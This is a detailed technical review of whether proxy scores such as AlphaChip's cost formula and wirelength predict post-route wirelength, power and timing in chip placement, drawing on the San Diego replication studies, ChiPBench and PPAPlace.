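Goldie and colleagues also object that the correlation study used a single test case in an old technology. They write that in processes below 10 nanometers, wiring problems appear at lower densities, so the weights on density and congestion should probably be different at 45 nanometers. In the updated study, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on Ariane in ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometer process. They used 30 AlphaChip placements with a proxy cost below 1.0. If there is no association, tau has a standard deviation of 0.13 for a sample of that size.

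| Post-route metric | Tau with proxy cost | Pairs in the same numerical order | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% | 3.1 |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% | 2.5 |
| WNS | 0.051 | 53% | 0.4 |
| TNS | 0.090 | 55% | 0.7 |

The first two results would rarely occur by chance, so the proxy cost does carry information about wirelength and power at 7 nanometers. The study found no link to timing, but a modest one could still exist, because any true tau for TNS between about −0.17 and 0.35 lies within two standard deviations of the measured value. Distinguishing a tau of 0.09 from zero would require about 220 independent placements.

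For normally distributed data, a tau of 0.402 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.59. On average, a placement whose cost is two standard deviations better than the mean would then have wires about 1.2 standard deviations shorter. That is about 1.7% shorter if wirelength varies as much as it did when the researchers repeated AlphaChip's training on this design. The same calculation for power gives about 0.3%.

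Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on this proxy "is not a sound physical design strategy". Their results support this conclusion for timing, which the formula leaves out. The conclusion is too harsh for wirelength and power, because the proxy orders about two thirds of pairs correctly even within a narrow range of costs.

The sum of the three terms also correlated better with routed wirelength than any single term did. Tau was 0.402 for the sum, compared with 0.355 for the wirelength term, 0.297 for congestion and 0.299 for density. The pattern was the same for power. This is consistent with Goldie and Mirhoseini's advice to average several rough measures, whose errors can partly cancel.

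The update addresses the objection about old technology, as far as an academic design kit can, but not the objection about a single test case, because both studies use Ariane. Placement also appears to have little effect on Ariane's results. In the 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues randomly swapped blocks of the same size in an AlphaChip placement and ran the result through the commercial tool, six times for each design. On Ariane, wires became 16% longer on average and power rose by 1.5%. On BlackParrot, a larger processor with four cores, the increases were 34% and 6.5%. One of the six shuffled versions of Ariane had a better TNS than the original, 16 nanoseconds against 26. When placement has so little effect on a metric, there is little variation for a placement score to predict, so the correlation with power might be stronger on a harder design.

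Neither the first study nor the update explains the cutoff. An appendix to the update lists the earlier criticisms with the researchers' answers. It covers the old technology but not the cutoff, the weights or the evidence from AutoDMP.

### The weights

According to Goldie and colleagues, Google engineers told the San Diego group before publication that it had failed to tune the weights for a very different technology. Cheng and colleagues say that Google engineers supplied the weights of 0.5, and TILOS's log for August 2022 records that Google used a density weight of 0.5 in its internal runs. These accounts are compatible, because the group may have received weights that suited Google's newer chips and then used them unchanged at 45 nanometers.

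The updated study keeps the weights at 0.5 but moves to 7 nanometers, which is closer to the conditions Google chose those weights for. However, nobody has published a correlation study with retuned weights.

Retuning the weights is unlikely to produce a strong correlation with timing, because none of the three terms in the updated study had a tau above 0.15 in absolute value with either timing metric. A weighted sum can correlate better than its individual terms, as it did for wirelength, but these terms show almost no correlation with timing. Rescoring the 15 placements at 45 nanometers with the AlphaChip paper's weights of 0.01 puts about two thirds of pairs in the right order for routed wirelength, slightly more than before. In more than 60% of pairs, however, the placement with the lower cost has the worse TNS.

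### What the AutoDMP paper found

Finally, Goldie and colleagues argue that another group used similar proxies and found that they do correlate with final metrics. They cite *AutoDMP* (Agnesina, Rajvanshi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a placement program from the chipmaker Nvidia.

The AutoDMP paper reports no correlation coefficient. The closest it comes is saying that, in the researchers' experiments, the opportunity to optimize timing and power depends "to a degree" on wirelength, density and congestion. It also cites Circuit Training as having demonstrated that these measures are effective proxies, so it partly repeats Google's evidence. Agnesina and colleagues warn that estimates made after placement might not correlate precisely with post-route results, and their conference slides on the work list better proxies as future work.

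AutoDMP also measures wirelength and congestion differently from AlphaChip. It estimates each net's wirelength as the length of a near-optimal tree of horizontal and vertical wires connecting the net's pins. This is usually closer to a real route than AlphaChip's estimate, which is half the perimeter of the rectangle enclosing the pins. AutoDMP computes wirelength after placing every logic cell individually, whereas AlphaChip works with clusters of cells. AutoDMP estimates congestion by spreading each net's wiring evenly over the net's rectangle.

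AutoDMP also keeps the three measures separate instead of adding them into one score. It generates 1,000 placements per design and looks for those that no other placement beats on all three measures. It then groups these by similarity and sends five to the commercial tool. The paper reports the best of the five.

That procedure produced layouts that were good overall and had good timing, but the timing could be due as much to the final choice among five fully measured candidates as to the proxies. Agnesina and colleagues also suggest that timing was good because most of their test designs had little congestion and because the less dense placements left room for the commercial tool to fix slow paths. The paper therefore supports using such measures to shortlist candidates, a weaker claim than the one Goldie and colleagues attribute to it.

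### Repeat runs with nearly equal costs

Both studies also repeated whole searches on the same design to see how much the results varied. The table gives the standard deviation of each quantity as a percentage of its average.

| Search method and technology | Runs | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength | Power | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, 7 nm | 9 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 55% |
| Simulated annealing, 7 nm | 10 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 36% |
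| AlphaChip, 45 nm | 18 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 57% |
| Simulated annealing, 45 nm | 6 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 54% |

All four rows are for Ariane, and annealing minimized the same proxy cost as AlphaChip. In the nine AlphaChip runs at 7 nanometers, TNS ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Two of those placements had costs of 0.964 and 0.965, and the first had more than twice the TNS of the second. In the six annealing runs at 45 nanometers, costs lay between 0.751 and 0.755 while TNS varied by a factor of four. Two nearly equal costs are therefore little help in predicting which placement will have better timing, or by how much.

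Some of this variation may be noise from the commercial tool, whose optimization steps can respond strongly to small changes in the input. Such noise limits how well any proxy can correlate with TNS. If half the variance in TNS came from such noise, even a perfect score of the placement could not correlate above 0.71 (the square root of one half) with a single TNS measurement.

The repeat runs don't show how large the noise is, because each run produced a different placement and some of the timing differences must be real. Separating the noise from the real differences would require running one placement through the tool many times with trivial changes, such as lengthening the clock period by a picosecond.

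The nine AlphaChip runs also gave a result that favors the proxy cost, as the placement with the lower cost had the smaller TNS in 31 of their 36 pairs. This is a tau of 0.72, or 2.7 standard deviations from zero, on the same design and in the same technology where the sample of 30 showed no detectable link. The result did not recur in other small sets, where the count was 29 of 45 pairs for the ten annealing runs at 7 nanometers and 9 of 15 for six AlphaChip runs at 45 nanometers that TILOS lists separately. The researchers did not set up the nine runs to test this question, so the result is more a reason to collect a larger sample than evidence against the correlation study.

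### Lowering the cost of finished placements

A search changes placements to lower the proxy cost, which a correlation over fixed placements doesn't capture. TILOS reports a small experiment that comes closer to a search. It took those six AlphaChip placements at 45 nanometers and applied coordinate descent, which improves a placement by adjusting one component at a time. It then ran the new versions through the commercial tool.

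| Average of six placements | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.842 | 0.735 | −13% |
| Wirelength term | 0.105 | 0.093 | −12% |
| Routed wirelength (meters) | 4.88 | 4.85 | −0.7% |
| Power (milliwatts) | 834.2 | 831.9 | −0.3% |
| TNS (nanoseconds) | 68 | 64 | −6% |

The proxy cost fell by nine times its standard deviation across the original six placements, while routed wirelength fell by about a quarter of its standard deviation. Total negative slack (TNS) improved in four placements and worsened in two, in one case from 40 to 126 nanoseconds.

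This resembles causal Goodhart, in which improving the proxy does not improve the goal as their correlation would suggest. The reason may be that part of the improvement in proxy cost came from the estimated positions of the logic-cell clusters, which the commercial tool discards.

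## Replications of AlphaChip against other placers

The correlation studies compare AlphaChip's placements with one another. The San Diego group also compared them with placements from other programs and from human engineers, which tests whether the proxy cost correctly ranks layouts produced by different methods. The first comparison appeared in the 2023 study, and a larger one is in the updated study, which *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design* accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

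### One design flow for every placer

The updated study uses three open-source circuits. Ariane, the processor from the correlation studies, has about 100,000 logic cells. BlackParrot has 220 blocks of six sizes and at least 686,000 cells, and MemPool Group has 324 blocks of four sizes and more than 2.5 million cells. Cheng and colleagues built each circuit in three technologies, which makes nine cases. The 45-nanometer and 7-nanometer technologies are the academic ones from the correlation studies, and the 12-nanometer technology is a commercial one from GlobalFoundries.

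They compared these placers:

- **AlphaChip**, in one version trained from scratch on each circuit and another fine-tuned from a network that Google had already trained on its own chips.
- **Simulated annealing** on AlphaChip's proxy cost, in a new version that runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.
- **RePlAce**, an academic program that treats circuit components as electric charges and lets them push each other apart.
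- **The Concurrent Macro Placer**, a commercial program from Cadence that positions blocks and logic cells together.
- **Human experts** at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California, San Diego, who produced each layout in under 12 hours.

Every placement then went through the same Cadence tool for routing and final optimization. An earlier step may favor the commercial placer, because Cadence's synthesis software refined each circuit's logic around a layout from that placer before the comparison, and all the other methods had to use the refined circuit.

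### AlphaChip and simulated annealing

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven cases. AlphaChip did better on TNS. Cheng and colleagues count six cases in which it beat annealing, although the individual figures in their paper support at most five.

Both methods minimize the same cost, so comparing their results shows how well a lower cost predicts shorter wires and better timing. The placement with the lower cost had shorter wires in eight of the nine cases but a smaller TNS in only three. (One version of AlphaChip failed to converge on MemPool at 7 nanometers, so these counts use the other version there.) The tau values at 7 nanometers showed the same pattern.

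A comparison of total negative slack (TNS) based on one run of each method is weak evidence. On Ariane at 7 nanometers, fine-tuned AlphaChip beat simulated annealing, with a TNS of 105 nanoseconds against 141. But 141 was the worst of ten annealing runs on this design, and five of the other nine beat AlphaChip.

Annealing also needed much less computing than AlphaChip. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometers, fine-tuning AlphaChip took about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor (GPU) as ten ordinary processors. Annealing took about 900 processor-hours, and the commercial placer took fewer than three.

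### Human layouts with worse scores

The human experts did not minimize the proxy cost, and their layouts scored much worse on it than AlphaChip's on the two larger circuits. After routing, however, those same human layouts had shorter wires and better timing. The table compares each human layout with the one from the fine-tuned version of AlphaChip, except for MemPool at 7 nanometers, where it uses the version that converged.

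| Circuit and technology | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | +30% | −22% | −78% |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | +34% | −29% | −64% |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | +31% | −27% | −75% |
| MemPool, 45 nm | +55% | −4% | −63% |
| MemPool, 12 nm | +56% | −7% | −14% |
| MemPool, 7 nm | +52% | −10% | −69% |

Lower is better in every column, so the proxy cost ranked the wrong layout first in all six cases. The human layouts also used less power each time. Cheng and colleagues count five wins out of six for the humans, apparently because the logic-cell area of AlphaChip's layout of MemPool at 45 nanometers was smaller by less than 0.1%.

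The results were more mixed on Ariane, the smallest circuit. The human layouts had smaller TNS in all three technologies, but AlphaChip's had shorter wires in two of them.

BlackParrot at 45 nanometers shows how far the two rankings can differ. The table lists its six layouts from best to worst proxy cost and gives WNS and TNS as positive numbers, so larger values mean worse timing.

| Placer | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (meters) | Power (milliwatts) | WNS (picoseconds) | TNS (nanoseconds) |
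|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 205 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | 322 |

The layout with the worst proxy cost had the best timing. The annealing layout had the best proxy cost but the largest TNS, more than nine times that of the human layout. The layout with the lower proxy cost had the smaller TNS in only two of the 15 possible pairs.

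The error comes from the formula's density and congestion terms. The human layout's cost is 0.293 higher than fine-tuned AlphaChip's. Density accounts for 0.20 of the difference and congestion for 0.10, while the wirelength term favors the human layout by 0.01. The formula penalized the human layout for crowding that the router could handle, since the commercial tool routed it without breaking any manufacturing rules.

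This error depends partly on the weights. With the AlphaChip paper's weights of 0.01 in place of 0.5, the human layout would score 0.078 and AlphaChip's 0.084 (lower is better), which is the right order. The same change corrects the order for BlackParrot in all three technologies, but not for MemPool in any of them. This is only a rough test, because AlphaChip would have found different layouts if it had trained with those weights.

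The human layout's advantage in wirelength is too large to be explained by luck. In the 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues ran an older version of AlphaChip on this design 18 times. Routed wirelength averaged 37.9 meters with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the human layout's 25.9 meters is about four standard deviations below the average. TNS averaged 1,346 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 915, so the human layout's 322 is about one standard deviation better. The stronger evidence on timing is that the human layout beat AlphaChip in all nine cases.

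### Objections to the 2023 comparison

Goldie and colleagues reject the 2023 comparison because they think it did not run AlphaChip as the original paper describes. The updated study changed most of the conditions they criticized.

| Condition | Original paper (2021) | First study (2023) | Updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None | Google's released network, trained on 20 blocks |
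| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on the new circuit | Under 6 hours | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations, with restarts |
| Technology | 7 nm or below | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Pre-training lets the network practice on other chips before it places a new one. Goldie and colleagues call this the method's key advantage, and compare leaving it out to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that has never seen a game. They report that on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. But the chip-design researcher Igor Markov wrote in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google's instructions for its public code did not require pre-training, and that tests inside Google had found little benefit from it.

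The updated study supports Markov on Ariane, where training from scratch took about as long as fine-tuning and, at 7 and 12 nanometers, ended with a proxy cost less than 2% higher. It supports Goldie and colleagues on the larger circuits. In the five large cases where both versions converged, the pre-trained version had a proxy cost 8% to 15% lower and wires 6% to 31% shorter. Leaving out pre-training therefore put AlphaChip at a disadvantage in 2023, but even with pre-training it did not match the human experts, or the commercial placer on wirelength.

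Those five cases also support the proxy cost, because the version with the lower cost had shorter wires and lower power in all five and a smaller TNS in four. So the proxy may rank AlphaChip's own layouts of a large circuit fairly well, even though it ranks them incorrectly against human layouts. This is probably because AlphaChip's layouts are about equally crowded, so the formula's error about crowding mostly cancels out. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometers, the density term was 0.79 and 0.76 for the two AlphaChip layouts and 1.16 for the human one.

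Experience collectors are programs that try out placements and send the results to the network as training data. Cheng and colleagues argue that using fewer of them slows training without making the final placement worse, and that eight GPUs are enough. They cite a 2022 paper by Summer Yue and colleagues at Google for both points, and that paper recommends the eight-GPU setup. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better placements, but the experiment they reproduce used at most eight, so it doesn't show that 16 would have helped.

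The San Diego group checked its replication more directly by running its fine-tuned AlphaChip on Google's own 7-nanometer version of Ariane, the only one of its test circuits that Google has released. It reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 that Google published as a reference. A faulty setup or a lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results, at least on a circuit of that size.

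**Training length.** In 2023, the San Diego group published training curves for four of its six cases. Goldie and colleagues found that training had diverged in two of them, meaning that the network's error had jumped instead of settling, and that the network was still improving when the other two runs ended. The updated study doubled the number of iterations and restarted runs that diverged.

### What remains disputed

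AlphaChip's training does not always converge. Cheng and colleagues found that one run can learn normally while another with the same circuit, machine and random seed does not learn at all. They also joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a circuit with 532 blocks. Training from scratch failed in all three attempts. The fine-tuned version converged after 189 hours, but its wires were an estimated 14% longer than those produced by simulated annealing.

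Google, by contrast, says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Both reports could be accurate if Google's internal settings differ from the public ones or its blocks are easier to place. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because Google has not released those blocks.

Google has also not released the 20 blocks it used for pre-training or the chip blocks behind the main results of the 2021 paper. Goldie and colleagues respond that all the reinforcement-learning code is public and that the parts available only in compiled form are enough to reproduce the method. They also complain that the San Diego group did not supply the circuit files behind its 45-nanometer results despite more than ten requests. The group has since published its data and scripts. Its 12-nanometer results remain hard to check because it reports them only as ratios, to protect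 the manufacturer's trade secrets.

**Representative circuits.** The 7-nanometer versions of BlackParrot and MemPool use an academic design kit and simplified models of memory blocks. Google's Ariane comes from a real manufacturing process, but the released file lacks the timing and layout information that a full design flow needs, so Cheng and colleagues had only an estimate of its wirelength, made after placing the logic cells. By that estimate, the commercial placer's wires were 21% shorter than fine-tuned AlphaChip's, although its proxy cost was 24% higher. The layout with the lower proxy cost again had the longer wires.

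The human layouts of BlackParrot and MemPool beat AlphaChip's at 45, 12 and 7 nanometers, which suggests that old technology did not cause AlphaChip's losses. It is unknown whether human layouts would also win on Google's blocks, but Google's own blind comparison there favored AlphaChip.

Google now recommends using a newer program, DREAMPlace, to position logic cells in AlphaChip instead of the original method. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the claims of the 2021 paper. They ran it on three designs but dropped the results from the journal article on the reviewers' recommendation. The published comparison is therefore a better guide to the 2021 method than to what Google's engineers use today.

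### *Stronger Baselines*, Markov's critique and *Nature*'s review

The dispute began inside Google with *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, a manuscript from early 2022 by a group of Google researchers and outside collaborators that included Satrajit Chatterjee and Markov. It reported that an improved form of annealing typically reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in less time. The group tested 20 of Google's chip blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. They did not measure post-route metrics, so the results show how well each method minimizes the proxy, but not whether the proxy is a good one.

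In February 2022 a Google committee refused to approve the manuscript for publication. Goldie and colleagues say the committee found that the manuscript's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing.

Google fired Chatterjee that March, after he had alleged within the company that the AlphaChip research was fraudulent. He sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower law, and Markov reports that a judge let the case go ahead in August 2023. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They also quote a court declaration that says Chatterjee told a Google investigator there was no evidence for his suspicion.

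The San Diego group presented its first study in March 2023 as an invited conference paper without peer review. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had both left Google by then, said in a statement that month that the study "mischaracterizes" their work, Communications of the ACM reported. By November 2024 both were at Google DeepMind and Stanford. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, co-developed RePlAce, reviewed the AlphaChip paper for *Nature* and supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s.

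Markov's critique, which first appeared in June 2023, concludes that AlphaChip lags behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. It relies mainly on *Stronger Baselines* and the first San Diego study, so it is not a third independent test. Markov also cites a 2023 macro-placement contest in which the top six teams all used conventional optimization, but Google did not enter, and the contest did not score timing or power.

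Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*. The April 2024 version of the critique discloses both facts, but Goldie and colleagues say that the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024 disclosed neither.

On September 20, 2023, *Nature* added a note to the AlphaChip paper warning that its performance claims had "been called into question", and began an investigation that included a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who wrote in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published the AlphaChip team's addendum. Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and released the pre-trained network that the updated San Diego study later used.

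The addendum did not satisfy the critics. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that outsiders still could not verify Google's claims and that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. *Nature*'s review supports the paper's account of its own experiments but did not compare the placers on circuits that others can use. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by researchers outside Google that had reproduced the 2021 results.

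## Full-flow benchmarks of other AI chip placers

AlphaChip's proxy cost ranks placements fairly well by wirelength and power but hardly at all by timing. Most other AI placers minimize a simpler score, the total half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) of all nets. Many minimize only macro HPWL, which covers just the connections among the large blocks and can be computed before any logic cell is placed. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) describes the full HPWL as closer to final performance but warns that both scores may fail to reflect it. *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defends using wirelength because the full design flow can take weeks and longer wires add delay and power.

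### ChiPBench

Even the proxy scores in different papers can be hard to compare. Madden (2026) pointed out in a conference talk that one paper reports a score of 1.67 for the AI placer ChiPFormer, while another reports 3.35 on the same benchmark. The conventional placer RePlAce scores about 2.15 (lower is better), so ChiPFormer is much better than RePlAce by the first score and much worse by the second.

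*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark of 20 open-source circuits, including processors, a small graphics chip and network controllers. It runs every placer through the same complete flow using OpenROAD, a set of open-source tools that turn a circuit's source code into a routed layout.

On the eight circuits that contain large blocks, Wang and colleagues replaced OpenROAD's block placer with six other programs in turn and left the later steps to OpenROAD. They did not run AlphaChip, because its training can let blocks overlap. One of the six is the San Diego group's simulated annealing program, which optimizes the same three terms as AlphaChip.

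The table gives each placer's average result relative to OpenROAD's default placer, which scores 1. Lower is better in every column.

| Placer | Method | HPWL | Power | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | Automatic tuning of DREAMPlace | 0.892 | 1.013 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| DREAMPlace | Gradient descent | 0.974 | 1.015 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| ChiPFormer | Learning from other chips' layouts | 0.976 | 1.015 | 1.031 | 1.355 |
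| WireMask-EA | Evolutionary search | 1.027 | 1.015 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| Simulated annealing | Random changes | 1.044 | 1.062 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| MaskPlace | Reinforcement learning | 1.119 | 1.051 | 1.014 | 0.978 |

All six placers did worse than the default overall on power and WNS, but two did slightly better on TNS. On individual circuits, the default had the better WNS in 33 of 48 comparisons and the better TNS in 28. Of the six, AutoDMP had the shortest HPWL and the worst timing, while MaskPlace had the longest HPWL and the best timing.

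In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) again call the AI placers' final results unsatisfactory. They point to two neglected factors: how regularly the blocks line up and how data flows between them. Chen and Han (2026) report in *PPAPlace* that all six AI placers in ChiPBench did worse than Hier-RTLMP, an OpenROAD placer that takes the circuit's structure and data flow into account.

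That claim is too strong for individual circuits. In the ChiPBench figures that Chen and Han reproduce, the reinforcement-learning placer MaskRegulate had 76% less TNS than Hier-RTLMP on one version of Ariane and 3.4 times as much on another. On average, though, the default is hard to beat. *RollPlace* (2026) compared five placers in the same flow. Hier-RTLMP had the best average WNS, TNS and power, while the paper's own AI placer had the shortest wirelength.

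### Which scores predict which results

Wang and colleagues report that HPWL has a correlation of 0.92 with routed wirelength, 0.59 with area, 0.57 with power, −0.02 with WNS and −0.06 with TNS. They set the signs so that a positive value means a better HPWL goes with a better result.

A few extreme layouts can dominate correlations like these, so it is also useful to compare layouts in pairs. The published data cover seven layouts of each of the eight circuits, which gives 168 same-circuit pairs. The table shows how often the layout with the better score also had the better final result, excluding ties.

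| Score | Routed wirelength | Power | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro HPWL | 66% | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| HPWL | 90% | 78% | 50% | 49% |
| Congestion | 98% | 77% | 57% | 48% |

Random guessing would give 50%. With this many layouts, two standard deviations are about 11 percentage points, so a weak link to timing is possible but a strong one is unlikely. AlphaChip's tau values at 7 nanometers show the same pattern, so its formula is not the only one that predicts timing poorly. Macro HPWL, the score that many AI placers minimize, is the worst predictor of wirelength and power.

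Wang and colleagues tested the placement of logic cells on the 12 circuits without large blocks. DREAMPlace's half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) was 2% shorter than OpenROAD's on average, but its total negative slack (TNS) was 4.7 times as large. On one network controller, DREAMPlace's HPWL was 0.7% shorter, but its TNS was 679 nanoseconds, compared with 30 for OpenROAD.

### How total wire can fall while timing gets worse

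HPWL and power are sums over the whole chip, so saving wire anywhere tends to reduce both. WNS depends only on the slowest path. An invented circuit has three signal paths, each containing one net. A signal has 1,000 picoseconds to arrive, and its delay is the time it spends in logic gates plus 1 picosecond per micrometer of wire.

| Path | Time in gates (ps) | Net length, layout 1 (µm) | Arrival, layout 1 (ps) | Net length, layout 2 (µm) | Arrival, layout 2 (ps) |
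|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650 | 300 | 950 | 450 | 1,100 |
| B | 300 | 500 | 800 | 350 | 650 |
| C | 300 | 500 | 800 | 350 | 650 |
| Total wire | | 1,300 | | 1,150 | |

Layout 2 has 12% less wire, so a placer that minimizes HPWL selects it. But layout 2 misses the deadline by 100 picoseconds on path A, while layout 1 meets it on every path. The shorter wires on paths B and C don't help layout 2 meet the deadline because those signals already arrived early.

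ChiPBench's results on Ariane were similar. AutoDMP's layout had 17% less routed wire than the default placer's and used 2.5% less power, but its slowest signal was 0.98 nanoseconds late instead of 0.50, and its TNS was 3.2 times as large. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to buffers, small gates that break up a long wire and strengthen its signal. OpenROAD inserted fewer of them in AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left slow paths unrepaired.

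The length of the slowest path doesn't reliably predict its delay either. On Ariane, the slowest path in ChiPFormer's layout had a third more wire than the slowest path in AutoDMP's, but 9% less delay. HPWL also ignores detours around blocks. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) describes a placer that accounts for routing space and data flow, and it shortened the routed wires without optimizing wirelength.

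The mismatch also appears with commercial software, so OpenROAD's limitations cannot fully explain it. *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) gives DREAMPlace better starting positions and measures the results with Cadence's layout tool. On Ariane, wirelength fell but WNS got worse, which the paper attributes to the method not modeling timing paths.

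Wirelength and timing can also improve together. *MacroAgent* (2026) reports layouts with shorter wires, 43% better WNS and 68% better TNS than DREAMPlace's, again with Cadence's tool. It attributes the better timing to the shorter wires, but its program also arranges blocks more regularly and removes dead space between them, so the improvement may have another cause. *Order Matters* (2026) compares two AI placers in OpenROAD. The one with the lower HPWL had shorter routed wires on every circuit tested, better WNS on three circuits and better TNS on three.

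### Timing at four stages of the flow

If HPWL is a poor guide to timing, a placer could use a timing estimate from a later step. Chen and Han tested how late that step has to be. They produced 20 layouts of each of ten ChiPBench circuits by varying the settings of OpenROAD's hierarchical placer. They then ran all 200 layouts through the full flow, recorded the timing at each stage, and compared each stage's ranking with the final ranking.

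They use Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually larger for the same data.

| Score | Average correlation with final WNS | Range over ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | Under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network is built | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network is built | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
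| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (by definition) | | 3.7 |

Timing after global routing ranks layouts almost the same way as the final result and takes about a twentieth of the time. In OpenROAD, at least, measuring at that stage would seldom have changed which layout looked better. This is relevant to the complaint that Mirhoseini and colleagues measured AlphaChip's results after global routing.

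Timing analysis done before the clock network exists is hardly better than HPWL, because the tool has to assume an ideal clock and estimate the wiring from cell positions. Some papers still report these figures as final results. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026), for example, gives WNS and TNS from wire estimates made directly after placement.

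All 20 values in the first two rows are within 0.23 of zero, which is odd. With 20 unrelated layouts, chance alone gives Spearman's correlation a standard deviation of 0.23, so about a third of the values should be further from zero than that. This may be partly because the layouts came from a planned sweep of settings and not a random sample, but the study is worth repeating with other placers. Chen and Han list a repeat on DREAMPlace layouts as future work.

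### The gain from a better target

Chen and Han then trained a neural network to predict timing after global routing from the positions of blocks and cells. They trained it on 5,000 DREAMPlace layouts of ten circuits. They added the predicted WNS and TNS to the quantity DREAMPlace minimizes, and afterwards moved the blocks a little further in the direction that improved the prediction.

The table gives average timing on five other circuits after detailed routing. Hier-RTLMP scores 1, and lower is better.

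| Placer | What it optimizes | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | Wirelength and density | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| DREAMPlace 4.0 | The same, plus timing estimated before routing | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Re²MaP | Cost terms designed by hand | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PPAPlace | Wirelength, density and predicted timing after global routing | 0.78 | 0.49 |

PPAPlace improved WNS by an average of 22% and TNS by 51% over Hier-RTLMP, with power within 2%. Three of the five test circuits are close relatives of training circuits. On the other two, both versions of Ariane, WNS improved by 15% and TNS by 38%. Chen and Han chose the weight on predicted timing by trying four values on one of the test circuits, but the average gains are almost the same without that circuit, at 21% for WNS and 53% for TNS.

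These placers differ in more than their targets, so the table cannot show how much of the gain comes from the better target. A more direct test changed only the timing data that the network learned from. Tau between predicted and actual WNS was 0.13 with timing before routing, 0.31 with timing after global routing and 0.34 with final timing. Switching to timing after global routing more than doubled tau, but at 0.31 the network still puts only about two thirds of pairs in the right order.

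The network is also still a proxy, and optimizing too hard against it can make the real timing worse. On one processor, true WNS improved for about 20 steps of the final adjustment and then got worse. Chen and Han explain that the layouts no longer resembled the training data, which makes this a small case of extremal Goodhart. The network also ranked layouts from another placer less accurately, with Spearman's correlation falling from 0.77 to 0.61.

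### Open circuits and a simulated finish

Five of the eight ChiPBench circuits with large blocks are versions or parts of two processors, Ariane and BlackParrot, so the evidence covers fewer independent designs than circuits. Block placement also matters less on some circuits. The gains in *PlaceReasoner-Beta* were smaller on two circuits where blocks fill only 31% and 14% of the chip's core.

OpenROAD may put the AI placers at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their scores. Wang and colleagues had to convert files between formats. Unlike OpenROAD's own placer, the academic programs also have no setting for the minimum gap between blocks, and blocks that sit too close together can cause problems in later steps. Many of the finished layouts miss their timing targets by a wide margin, some by more than a nanosecond. A commercial team would revise such a design or slow its clock, which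 might change the placers' ranking.

Both studies take their "final" timing from a design tool's report, and Chen and Han's main experiments use a 45-nanometer cell library made for research. Neither study includes measurements from a manufactured chip. The correlation of 0.86 therefore shows that results from one stage of OpenROAD predict those from a later stage, but how well the later results predict a manufactured chip's performance remains untested.

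## Tests of evolved bin-packing heuristics on new distributions

A chip placer's score estimates a quantity that a later tool will measure. In bin packing, the evaluator can count the bins directly, so its score has no estimation error. If an evolved rule does worse in later use, the most likely cause is the choice of problems on which the search tested it.

### The problem and its usual score

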